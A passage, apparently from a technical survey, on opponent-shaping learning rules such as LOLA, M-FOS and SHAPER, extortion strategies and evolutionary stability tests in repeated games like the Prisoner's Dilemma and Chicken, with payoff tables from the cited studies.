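To influence this step, the learner has to work out how it changes with *x*. The prediction already contains a second derivative of V, so differentiating it gives a third derivative, ∂³V/∂*x*²∂*y*. A third-order learner would need fourth derivatives, and so on.

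In the ultimatum game above, the extra terms are all zero, so a second-order learner would take the same step as a LOLA learner. In a repeated game, payoffs depend on the two policies in a more complicated way, so the two learners can behave differently.

### The first test of an arms race

Foerster and colleagues used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners update their policies between whole repeated games. These are the average payoffs per round to the row learner:

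| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

Two naive learners end up defecting almost all the time. Two LOLA learners usually arrive at something like tit-for-tat and cooperate.

We can use this table as an invasion test. A LOLA newcomer among naive learners earns 0.71 more than they do, and LOLA learners still earn 0.50 more than naive learners when nearly everyone uses LOLA. LOLA therefore displaces naive learning from any starting share. A second-order newcomer among LOLA learners earns −1.17, 0.13 less than the LOLA learners earn from each other, so it cannot invade. It could invade a population of naive learners, but LOLA would do better there too.

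This differs from the Traveler's Dilemma, where each level of reasoning can invade the one below. The second-order learner correctly models how its LOLA opponent learns, while the LOLA learner wrongly assumes its opponent is naive, yet the second-order learner gains nothing from being right. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA is stable among learning rules that use gradients (the derivatives above), but did not claim to have proved it.

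### The missing entry

The table does not include a payoff for two second-order learners who meet each other. That payoff is needed to work out what happens when second-order learners are already common, but not whether a few newcomers can invade, since newcomers would rarely meet each other.

Let *s* be the missing payoff. In a population of LOLA and second-order learners, second order does better once its share exceeds

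0.13 / (*s* + 1.27)

provided that *s* is above −1.14. If *s* were −1.04, as it is for two LOLA learners, second order would spread once it made up more than about 57% of the population, and LOLA newcomers could not then invade it. If *s* were −1.14 or lower, LOLA would win from any starting mix.

The game's payoffs also limit how high the missing entry could be. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, so two identical learners cannot average more than −1 each. Even if the entry were −1, second-order learners would need to make up about 48% of the population before they began to spread.

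### How much the 2017 figures can support

Foerster and colleagues tested higher orders in only one game, with a single learning rate of 0.5. They did not separately test what happens when a learner assumes the wrong learning rate for the other learner.

Their learners also calculated every derivative exactly, which requires knowing both players' policies and payoffs. When learners have to estimate derivatives from sampled play, third derivatives are usually too noisy to be practical. This noise hurts even first-order LOLA. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 with exact derivatives and −1.17 with estimated ones, and the share of play consistent with tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66%.

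The payoff table has no error bars. In the comparison with exact derivatives, the standard deviation across 50 runs was 0.19, so the average is uncertain by about 0.03. If the test of higher orders used as many runs and had a similar spread, second order's deficit of 0.13 is probably real, but the difference between −1.14 and −1.17 could easily be due to chance.

### When learners misjudge each other

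In the same table, LOLA earns −1.28 per round against a naive learner and second-order LOLA earns −1.46. Second-order LOLA therefore loses 0.18 per round by overestimating its opponent's sophistication. Deep reasoners in the centipede game also lost by expecting too much sophistication.

Two LOLA learners also misjudge each other, since each expects the other to be naive. This does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it hurts both players in the tandem game, which Alistair Letcher and colleagues devised to expose the problem. Each player picks a number and earns twice that number minus the square of the two players' total. Naive learners settle on numbers that add up to 1 and earn 0 on average. Each LOLA learner raises its own number because it expects the other to lower theirs. With an assumed learning rate of 0.1, Hutter's formula gives a total of about 1.31, and each learner then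 loses 0.41 on average.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy is SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), which *LOQA* (2024) describes as a blend of LOLA and pure anticipation. SOS learners settle where naive learners do, and two SOS learners playing each other earn more than two LOLA learners do. But Hutter found that LOLA earns more than SOS whether the opponent uses LOLA or SOS. Selection between the two would therefore favour LOLA and leave everyone worse off, as selection for defectors does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

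The losses can be much larger in Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which two drivers lose 100 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. LOLA earned 0.94 against naive learners by going straight until they swerved, but two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 because neither swerved. With these payoffs, LOLA can invade a naive population but would stop growing at about 1% of the population.

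Part of this problem may arise because the LOLA step above approximates the effect of the other's change on V as linear. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA learners crashed in Chicken with this approximation but swerved without it. Hutter also saw crashes with the approximation when the assumed learning rate was high. But Lu and colleagues write their LOLA update without the approximation, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

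Learners can also be wrong about the other player's current policy. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a game where two players collect coloured coins, and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. LOLA learners picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's exact policies, and about 60% of the time when they had to infer those policies from behaviour.

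### How fast the other player learns

A LOLA learner that assumes the other player has a high learning rate in effect looks several of that player's steps ahead. Hutter treated this rate as a choice made by whoever deploys the learner, and tested whether higher rates win.

In his games, players meet once per learning step, but each can predict how the other will act against them, so a policy can reward predicted cooperation. The actual learning rate was always 1, but learners could assume a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defected when they assumed a rate far below 1 and cooperated almost always when they assumed about 3. At much higher assumed rates, they still cooperated most of the time, but less reliably. A learner that assumed 3 gained no advantage over one that assumed 1, so there was no arms race towards higher assumed rates.

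In Chicken, the choice of rate matters much more. Here two players who swerve earn 30 each, two who go straight lose 30 each, and a player who goes straight against one who swerves earns 40 while the other earns 0. Hutter's results for LOLA learners, in average payoffs to the row learner after 1,000 steps, were:

| Assumed rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
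| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Learners that assume a rate of 3 can invade a population using any of the other three rates, and none of the others can invade them. Selection among these four rates therefore settles on a moderate one. Hutter's explanation is that a learner that assumes a low rate hardly steers the other player, while one that assumes a high rate expects the other player to keep its current direction for longer than it does. The population gains little, because learners at a rate of 3 earn 21.2 from each other, while naive learners average 20.

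### Higher orders since 2017

Willi and colleagues studied what happens as the order of learning awareness keeps rising. If the learners' steps converge, each learner eventually predicts the other's step correctly, which removes the mismatch between two LOLA learners. The researchers measured the remaining mismatch as the gap between the step a learner expects and the step the other takes.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a learning rate of 0.03, this gap shrank from 0.002 for LOLA to 0.000005 for the second order, and it was smaller still for the fourth. But at this rate every method tested ended in mutual defection. At a rate of 1, the higher orders diverged, and the gap reached 381 for the fourth order. The higher orders were therefore more accurate only at the rate where steering was too weak to produce cooperation.

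In the tandem game, the steps can grow out of control as the order rises. With a learning rate of 1 and both numbers starting at 0, a naive learner raises its number by 2, a LOLA learner by 6, a second-order learner by 14 and a third-order learner by 30. Each order expects a larger increase from the other player, and raises its own number further to push the other player's number back down.

Willi and colleagues also trained a neural network to find steps that match both learners' expectations without going through the orders one by one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at a rate of 1, these learners came close to the best total payoff. But Willi and colleagues proved that even learners with correct expectations can leave the naive learners' resting points in the tandem game. Correcting LOLA's mistaken assumption, which Letcher had suspected was the cause of this problem, is therefore not enough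 to solve it.

Deeper anticipation without steering does not produce cooperation either. Willi and colleagues showed that competitive gradient descent, which others had taken for a form of higher-order LOLA, corresponds to higher and higher orders of anticipation alone. It led to mutual defection even at the high rate. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar recursion, in which each agent recalculates its step against the steps it expects from the others. However many times an agent recalculates, its policy moves only one step from where it started.

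Willi and colleagues paired each method with itself, so their results bear on the missing entry in the 2017 table. Higher-order learners defected against each other at the low rate and also did badly at the high one, so neither result suggests that second-order learners do well against each other. The 2017 test used a rate between these two, 0.5, so the results don't establish what the missing entry would be.

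Some recent work uses "second-order" in a different sense. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes an agent that estimates what an observer believes about the agent's hidden role. This is second-order theory of mind, but the agent doesn't have to expect the observer to be a shaper.

The 2017 test covered only learners that take small gradient steps, and Foerster and colleagues warned that other methods might exploit LOLA. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, exploits LOLA without second or higher derivatives or access to its opponent's learning rule. It treats each repeated game as a single move in a longer game and learns by trial and error which policy to play next to earn the most over 100 updates.

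Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways. With a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly varied candidates, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA −2.09 when they played each other. LOLA learners earned −1.09 from each other in the same tests, so this version of M-FOS could invade them. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so M-FOS gained nothing over cooperating. M-FOS can therefore exploit LOLA, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training method.

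M-FOS is hard to assign to an order of learning awareness. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, note that it disrupts naive and LOLA learners by changing its policy arbitrarily fast, while they can take only small steps. LOLA learners also ignore their own future learning and look only one step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) still lists this short horizon among LOLA's main limitations, along with its need to know the other agent's learning rule. The advantage of M-FOS over LOLA may therefore come from looking further ahead and changing its policy faster, not from a higher order of awareness.

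The figures for M-FOS come from agents that trained against one kind of opponent at a time. An M-FOS agent entering a mixed population would need a single policy that works against LOLA learners, naive learners and other M-FOS agents.

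## Testing which learning rules resist invasion

Second-order LOLA could not invade a population of LOLA learners, but one version of M-FOS could. Whether a learning rule survives therefore depends on which other rules turn up. Learning algorithms are usually too complicated for anyone to work out the result on paper, so researchers use a procedure called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to studies of automated bidding from around 2000. Applied to learning rules, it goes as follows:

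1. Choose a few candidate rules.
2. Simulate every pairing many times and average the payoffs, which gives an empirical payoff matrix.
3. Work out which rule, or mix of rules, selection leads to.
4. Look for a new rule that earns more in that population than the residents do.
5. If there is one, add it to the candidates and repeat.

### From simulations to a payoff table

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an auction. Three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another. Each bidder always bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would be worth to them. The researchers simulated each of the ten possible combinations of these strategies 10,000 times. If all three bid 30%, they earn 51.5 each on average. A bidder who switches to 50% earns 44.2, and one who switches to 70% earns 28.9, so bidding 30% resists both alternatives.

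However, 30% is the lowest bid among the candidates, so we cannot tell from the table whether 20% would do better. Guessing the missing entries from their neighbours is risky. Wellman and colleagues estimated what a 40% bidder would earn against two 30% bidders by averaging the entries for 30% and 50%, which gave 47.9. Simulation gave 50.5. The error of 2.6 is larger than the true gap between bidding 30% and 40%, which is only about 1.

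Chance also affects every entry. If a payoff has a standard deviation of 1 from run to run and a newcomer's true advantage over the residents is 0.05, it takes about 3,200 runs of each pairing before this advantage is twice its standard error. Researchers can reduce this number by correcting for luck. For example, a bidder who happens to value the items highly will do well whatever she bids, so researchers can subtract the part of her payoff that comes from her high values.

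Each run with learning rules is a whole course of training, so thousands of runs may take too much compute. The payoffs also depend on the learners' starting policies, their learning rates and how long they learn. A payoff table covers only one choice of these conditions, and another choice may change which rule wins.

The number of pairings grows quickly too. Ten rules make 55 pairings, counting each rule against itself. But checking whether one particular rule resists the other nine takes only ten, because newcomers are few and rarely meet each other.

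### Solving the table

The replicator dynamics can circle without settling, or end at different shares depending on where they start. Wellman and colleagues therefore recommend running them from many starting points and checking how much a player could still gain by switching rules at the end of each run.

Alpha-rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a single ranking instead. It models a population in which everyone uses the same rule until a mutant with another rule appears. The mutant either takes over or dies out, and its chance of taking over depends on how its payoff compares with the residents'. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect this chance. The population keeps moving from rule to rule, and each rule's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. Researchers raise α until the ranking stops changing.

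In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock replaces scissors, so each scores one-third. Wellman and colleagues also describe a ranking of 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. The version saved 99.4% of the way through came first with a score of 0.39. The version saved at 86.4% came fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer.

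Like the simulations in which Saponara and colleagues' biased reasoners took over completely, alpha-rank cannot represent a lasting mixture.

### The rule that nobody tried

The most serious problem is that the candidate rules may not include the one that would win. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) explains that researchers start with the most obvious candidates and use the first results to decide what to add. The set still covers only a small part of the possible rules, so a rule found to be stable is stable only against the others in the set.

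Researchers have studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for decades, but according to Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, most results rest on a few somewhat arbitrary opponents. They ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies. New strategies have also overturned old rankings. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies won the standard tournaments. More recently, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a machine-learned strategy that remembers two rounds and dominates evolving populations of well-known strategies.

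The best strategy for invading may not be the best for resisting invasion. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested every pair among 164 strategies. The best invaders had been trained to earn as much as possible, while the best resisters had evolved a handshake, a way of recognising their own kind, much like the newcomers in Heller and Mohlin's proof. A search that looks only for good invaders could miss these resisters.

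### Selfish learning against a fairness-minded rule

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) applies much of this procedure to two learning rules. Two players play a long repeated game, each with a strategy of five probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the LOLA experiments. At each learning step, a player considers a small random change to one of these probabilities.

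A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises her own payoff. The other rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two goals. Sometimes the learner accepts a change only if it raises the two players' total payoff, and sometimes only if it narrows the gap between them. If the gap is *d*, she pursues the total with probability

e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

where σ is her tolerance for inequality. With σ at 0.1, she pursues the total 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only about 1% of the time when it is 0.3.

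Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, and both players start by always defecting. Two selfish learners never stop defecting. A fairness-minded learner starts to cooperate occasionally because payoffs are equal but low. Her selfish partner exploits this, and she changes her strategy to close the resulting payoff gap. Eventually she cooperates mainly in response to cooperation. Her partner then earns more by cooperating too, and both end up better off. She has steered his learning without predicting it, whereas LOLA requires knowing how the other player learns.

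Two selfish learners starting from random strategies reach mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs and mutual defection in nearly all the rest, so their average payoff is roughly 0.06. When one of the two is fairness-minded, more than 99% of runs end in efficient and fair play, and each player earns about 1. A fairness-minded newcomer among selfish learners therefore earns over ten times as much as the residents.

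### The four possible outcomes

With two rules, what selection does depends on whether each can invade the other.

| Fairness-minded learners can invade | Selfish learners can invade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fairness-minded learning takes over |
| No | Yes | Selfish learning takes over |
| Yes | Yes | Both coexist |
| No | No | Each resists the other, and the starting shares decide |

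If all payoffs are equal, the shares of the two rules do not change. McAvoy and colleagues count the first two rows as one outcome, dominance, which makes four outcomes in all.

Selfish learning disappears from every starting mix if fairness-minded learners earn at least as much as selfish learners from both types of partner, and strictly more from at least one. In the example, their advantage is very large with selfish partners. It must be small with fairness-minded partners, because a selfish learner also earns close to 1 from them. Selection should therefore remove most selfish learners quickly and the last few slowly.

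The outcome depends on the learning horizon, the number of learning steps after which selection compares payoffs. Below about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over, because fairness-minded learners have made concessions that their partners have not yet returned. Between about 20 and 60 steps, each rule resists the other. Beyond about 60, fairness-minded learning takes over. These thresholds apply when selection compares what players earn at the end of the horizon. If it compared total earnings over the horizon, fairness-minded learning would need longer to take over, because the early losses would count too.

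McAvoy and colleagues repeated the analysis for other games. The table shows how often each pair came close to the highest total payoff, and which rule wins when the horizon is long.

| Game | Two selfish learners | One of each | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is best | 6% | over 99% | Fairness-minded |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% | Fairness-minded |
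| Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns is worst | 3% | 20% | Fairness-minded |
| Stag Hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% | Fairness-minded |
| Snowdrift, cooperating is best | 25% | 98% | Fairness-minded |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |

In the hero game, a version of the battle of the sexes, selfish learners usually settle on the outcome one player prefers. This is unfair, but the average payoff is as high as it can be, and selection acts only on the average, so fairness-minded learners gain no advantage there. They displace selfish learners only when selfish pairs tend to get stuck at poor outcomes and the same two players stay together long enough for one to lead the other to a better outcome.

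Both goals are necessary. A learner who cares only about the total payoff cooperates unconditionally, and the selfish partner exploits her. One who cares only about fairness often ends up with equal but low payoffs.

The result has two weaknesses. McAvoy and colleagues usually chose σ separately for each game to maximize the fairness-minded learner's payoff against a selfish one, although they report similar results with σ fixed at 0.25. More importantly, they compared only these two learning rules and did not test whether a LOLA learner, or any other shaper, could invade a population of fairness-minded learners.

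In every game studied, the selfish learner earned at least as much as her fairness-minded partner, yet selection still eliminated her in most of them. Extortion, the simplest form of steering, fails for the same reason.

### How extortion works

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed relationship between the two payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

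Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. An extortioner who wants twice her partner's payoff cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner has cooperated, and never after he has defected. If he cooperates in a share *y* of the rounds over a long game, she cooperates in a share 5*y*/7. Their average payoffs are then:

- Partner: 3 × 5*y*/7 − *y* = 8*y*/7
- Extortioner: 3*y* − 5*y*/7 = 16*y*/7

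She earns exactly twice as much as he does for any value of *y*. His payoff also rises with *y*, so if he learns to increase his payoff, he ends up always cooperating. The extortioner does not need to know how he learns, or even that he learns. In general, if cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, and she wants χ times his payoff, her probability of cooperating after he cooperates is (*b* + χ*c*)/(*c* + χ*b*).

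### Why extortioners lose the population

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, worked out what happens to such players under selection. With the payoffs above, their formulas give the row player these average payoffs per round. Pavlov is the rule from Heller's model that cooperates unless the two players acted differently in the previous round.

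| | Against extortioner | Against Pavlov | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.84 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 0.42 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Always cooperate | 1.14 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

The extortioner never earns less than her opponent. She earns twice as much as Pavlov or a player who always cooperates, and ties with a defector. But two extortioners earn nothing from each other, because each cooperates less often than the other until neither cooperates at all.

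Whether a strategy spreads depends on how its payoff compares with the population average, not with its partner's payoff. In a population of Pavlov players, an extortioner earns 0.84 and her partner earns 0.42, but she cannot spread because the other residents earn 2 from each other. In a population of extortioners, a Pavlov newcomer earns 0.42 while the residents earn 0 from each other. Pavlov therefore replaces extortion from any starting share, even though a Pavlov player earns less than any extortioner she meets.

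Extortioners can invade a population that always cooperates because they earn 2.29 against cooperators, who earn only 2 against each other. Their share stops growing at 20%, where the low payoffs from meeting other extortioners cancel this advantage and everyone earns 1.83 on average. Pavlov players and defectors can both invade this mixture.

A ranking method places the extortioner above Pavlov if it compares only what each earns from the other, but below Pavlov if it compares what each earns in the population as a whole.

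Direct contests matter in very small populations. In a population of one extortioner and one Pavlov player, the extortioner earns more. With these payoffs, Pavlov always has the advantage once there are more than three players. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed any strategy that remembers one round, selection favoured extortion only in small populations.

Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. A Pavlov newcomer among defectors earns −0.5 while the defectors earn 0, so Pavlov spreads only if it already makes up more than half the population. Extortioners earn the same as defectors and can become common by chance, after which Pavlov can invade them. In the simulations, adding extortioners to a mixture of defectors and Pavlov players made Pavlov the most common type in large enough populations.

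Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze likewise concluded in 2013 that extortion is unstable because extortioners do badly against each other. Hilbe and colleagues note in their preprint, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), that Adami and Hintze also considered extortioners who recognise each other by a tag and extort only outsiders. If tagged players cooperate with each other and earn a payoff of 2, they resist Pavlov once they are common. But they would have to make up more than 42% of the population to spread among Pavlov players, and the protection would last only until outsiders could copy the tag.

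### Generous players and people

Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) that a related set of generous strategies replaces extortioners in large populations. Like an extortioner, a generous player forces a fixed relationship between the payoffs, but she takes the larger share of the loss when cooperation is incomplete.

*Outlearning extortioners* shows that extorting such a player backfires. With the payoffs above, full cooperation earns each player 2. Suppose a generous player's payoff always falls short of 2 by twice as much as her partner's does. An extortioner who demands twice her payoff gets 1.33 and leaves her 0.67. If he demands three times her payoff, he gets only 1.2, whereas he would get 2 by demanding equal shares.

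People do not always give in to extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous programs did.

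McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants initially cooperated about 31% of the time against both the strongest extortioner and the most generous program. By the end, they cooperated 33% of the time with the extortioner and 85% with the generous program, although cooperating was equally profitable in both cases. A selfish learner would have learned to cooperate with both. The experiment had only 60 participants across four versions, but the result suggests that extortion depends on the other player caring only about her own payoff.

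### Extortion between separate populations

Extortioners do better when they belong to one population and their partners to another, because they then never meet other extortioners. But once their partners always cooperate, an extortioner earns 2.29 and a defector earns 3, so extortioners have an incentive to defect. If they do, their partners stop cooperating.

Extortion therefore lasts only if the extortioners' population adapts much more slowly than the other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at a similar speed, but when the microbes evolved much faster, the hosts became extortioners and, in the preprint's example, took more than 90% of the gains. This is another case of the Red King effect.

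Jost and Li (2010), in *Learning, evolution and population dynamics*, simulated buyers and sellers who learn from past deals while selection acts on both populations. In each round, a buyer and a seller each name a price from 0 to 50 and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Any price can be an equilibrium if everybody expects it. Populations with simpler learning rules usually got the better price because they settled on a favourable one sooner, and the other side then had to accept it.

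## Populations that mix naive learners and shapers

The tests of LOLA and M-FOS used fixed pairs of learners. In a larger population, a shaper may meet each partner only once, share a group with several naive learners, or have mostly other shapers as partners. Researchers have simulated all three situations, but they set the number of agents using each learning rule in advance. Their results therefore show how shapers influence a population. Whether shapers would spread has to be inferred from the payoffs.

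### Two hundred thousand strangers

Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents that play one game with each random partner and start out choosing roughly at random. Some are naive learners, and the others use a version of LOLA that includes the anticipation term.

In their version of the Stag Hunt, a player gets 1 for hunting a hare, 0 for hunting a stag alone and 1.8 for hunting a stag with a partner. Hunting stags is better only if more than 56% of the other players do it. A population of naive learners starts with about 50% hunting stags and ends up hunting hares, while a population of LOLA learners ends up hunting stags.

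The first learning step shows why. Suppose two agents each hunt stags half the time. Hunting stags earns an agent 0.9 on average and hunting hares earns it 1, so a naive learner's derivative is −0.1 and it moves towards hares. A LOLA learner also accounts for its partner learning to hunt stags more often if it does so itself. At the learning rate of 1 that Bouteiller and colleagues use, this adds 0.18, so the derivative becomes +0.08 and the LOLA learner moves towards stags.

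In mixed populations, LOLA learners lead everyone to hunt stags only if they make up more than 86% of the agents. This threshold falls as stags become more valuable, and it reaches zero when a shared stag is worth 2. At that value, hunting stags and hunting hares are equally good in a population that chooses at random, so any push towards stags is enough.

This does not help LOLA invade. A single LOLA learner among naive ones at first hunts stags more often than they do, when stag hunting still has the lower payoff, and later hunts hares like everyone else. Above the threshold, LOLA learners lead the population to a final payoff of 1.8 instead of 1, but naive learners get it too.

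In Hawk-Dove, two LOLA learners that only play each other both end up choosing Hawk 70% of the time, which leaves them worse off than at the equilibrium. In the large population, the overall mix instead reaches the usual equilibrium under both naive learning and LOLA, although LOLA learners take longer to get there. Most agents become nearly pure Hawks or nearly pure Doves. When half the agents used each rule, LOLA learners were as common among the Hawks as among the Doves.

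The learning rules differ most in rock-paper-scissors. Naive learners split into three equal groups, each of which nearly always plays a different action. The groups persist at first because an agent that almost never tries the other actions learns about them very slowly. After about 4,000 steps, the groups become slightly unequal and start to chase each other in a cycle. LOLA learners all come to play the three actions with equal probability, and they bring the whole population to this strategy even when 70% of it is naive.

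In each game, then, the two rules earn the same once a mixed population has settled. If selection acted on these final payoffs, each rule's share of the population would stay where it started. The payoffs are equal largely because agents are paired at random. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that if the same two agents always met, each Hawk-Dove pair would settle on one Hawk and one Dove. The rule that more often produced the Hawk would then earn more.

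### Several shapers in one group

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, studied groups of three to five players who stay together for 1,000 repeated games of 100 rounds each. The naive learners update after every game. The shapers use SHAPER, a successor to M-FOS in which one neural network both plays and tracks how its partners change across games.

A single shaper usually raised the group's total payoff above what naive learners achieve alone, and it did so more than LOLA in most games. In groups of three it also exploited its partners. The benefit shrank as groups grew, and in the larger groups shaping sometimes did no better than naive learning. Adding more shapers had different effects in the four games:

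| Game | What cooperation requires | Effect of more shapers on total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each cooperator adds to the total | Highest at about one-third shapers, then falls |
| Snowdrift | One player clears the road | Rises |
| Tragedy of the commons | Enough players pay to preserve a resource | No improvement beyond groups of three |
| Stag Hunt | A majority joins the hunt | No improvement beyond groups of three |

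In Snowdrift, extra shapers make it easier to settle which naive learner shovels. The last two games need several players to cooperate at once. In groups of three, two shapers managed this by having one cooperate while the other did not, but they failed in larger groups.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest why one-third is best. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives 2 to every other player. Suppose that mutual defection earns 1 each, and take the extreme case in which shapers always defect and get every naive learner to cooperate. The payoffs in a group of three are then:

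| Shapers in the group | Each shaper earns | Each naive learner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

In this example, a shaper always earns more than a naive learner would in its place, so selection would increase the share of shapers past one-third until they took over. If three shapers then defected against each other, everyone would earn 1, as the naive learners did at the beginning.

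Souly and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm that selects among whole groups of shapers. Each group plays against copies of the same naive partners, and the most successful groups produce the next generation. Shapers never meet members of another group, so the algorithm favours shapers that work well together. The number of shapers per group stays fixed.

### Training against a mixed pool

The shapers in those groups learned with the same few partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) drew each agent's partners from a pool of naive learners and other learning-aware agents.

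The learning-aware agents remember a whole series of repeated games with the same partner and update only when the series ends, while the naive agents remember only the current game and update after each one. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

Meulemans and colleagues first built up the pool's behaviour in steps, using exact derivatives. A learning-aware agent that trained only against naive learners became an extortioner, with a policy close to the formula Press and Dyson discovered. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

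Hilbe and colleagues studied extortioners with fixed strategies, which earned nothing from each other. Here both players keep learning, and because each rewards the other's cooperation, they shift from extortion to cooperation.

Each LOLA agent tries to steer an imagined naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the real agent, and two LOLA agents cooperate. With 20 steps, the imagined learner has changed too much, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little. Adding some of the naive derivative back into the update improved their payoffs.

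In their main experiment, Meulemans and colleagues trained neural networks in a pool of four learning-aware agents and ten naive ones. A learning-aware agent met a naive partner in three out of four matches. Each match lasted 20 games of 10 rounds, and the agent had to infer its partner's type from how it played. The learning-aware agents extorted the naive ones and cooperated with each other.

The training method also mattered. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks in the same pool with the M-FOS learning method, the whole group fell into defection. A naive agent averages over many parallel games before it updates, so any single action has little effect on its learning. The M-FOS method weights the current game too heavily to pick up this effect.

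They also tested a two-player game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and players can briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. The naive agents still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. Two learning-aware agents from a mixed pool shared the cleaning more fairly.

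### Taking the naive learners away

When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma pool, the learning-aware agents defected against each other. An agent that never sees a partner learn cannot discover that its cooperation can change the partner's behaviour. With naive learners in the pool, even agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate, because rewarding a naive partner's cooperation is profitable.

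If agents kept the behaviour they had learned in the mixed pool, selection alone would probably replace naive agents with learning-aware ones, whatever the starting share of each. Two players can earn at most 2 between them in a round, and an extortioner gets the larger part, so a naive learner earns less than 1 against one. Two learning-aware agents earn about 1 each. A learning-aware agent among naive ones also earns more than they do, because naive learners defect against each other and earn about 0.

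It is unclear whether cooperation would survive if naive learners disappeared. Agents that had already learned to extort reached cooperation when they trained only with each other, so they may no longer need naive partners. Agents that never met naive partners got stuck in defection. If cooperation did break down, everyone would earn about 0, and naive learners would no longer be at a disadvantage. They might then drift back and cooperation could begin again, but nobody has simulated this.

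The successor experiment, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), included no naive learners. Agents played half their games against each other and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies that depend only on the previous round. Every game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents were not told whom they were playing.

The agents learned to cooperate with each other. To show how, Weis and colleagues first trained one agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to infer its opponent's strategy within a single game and best-respond to it. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two such extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation.

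Each agent in this pool therefore learns at two speeds. It adapts as a naive learner within a game, which lets others extort it, and learns more slowly across games how to extort others. The naive learners cannot be removed from such a population because every shaper is also a naive learner.

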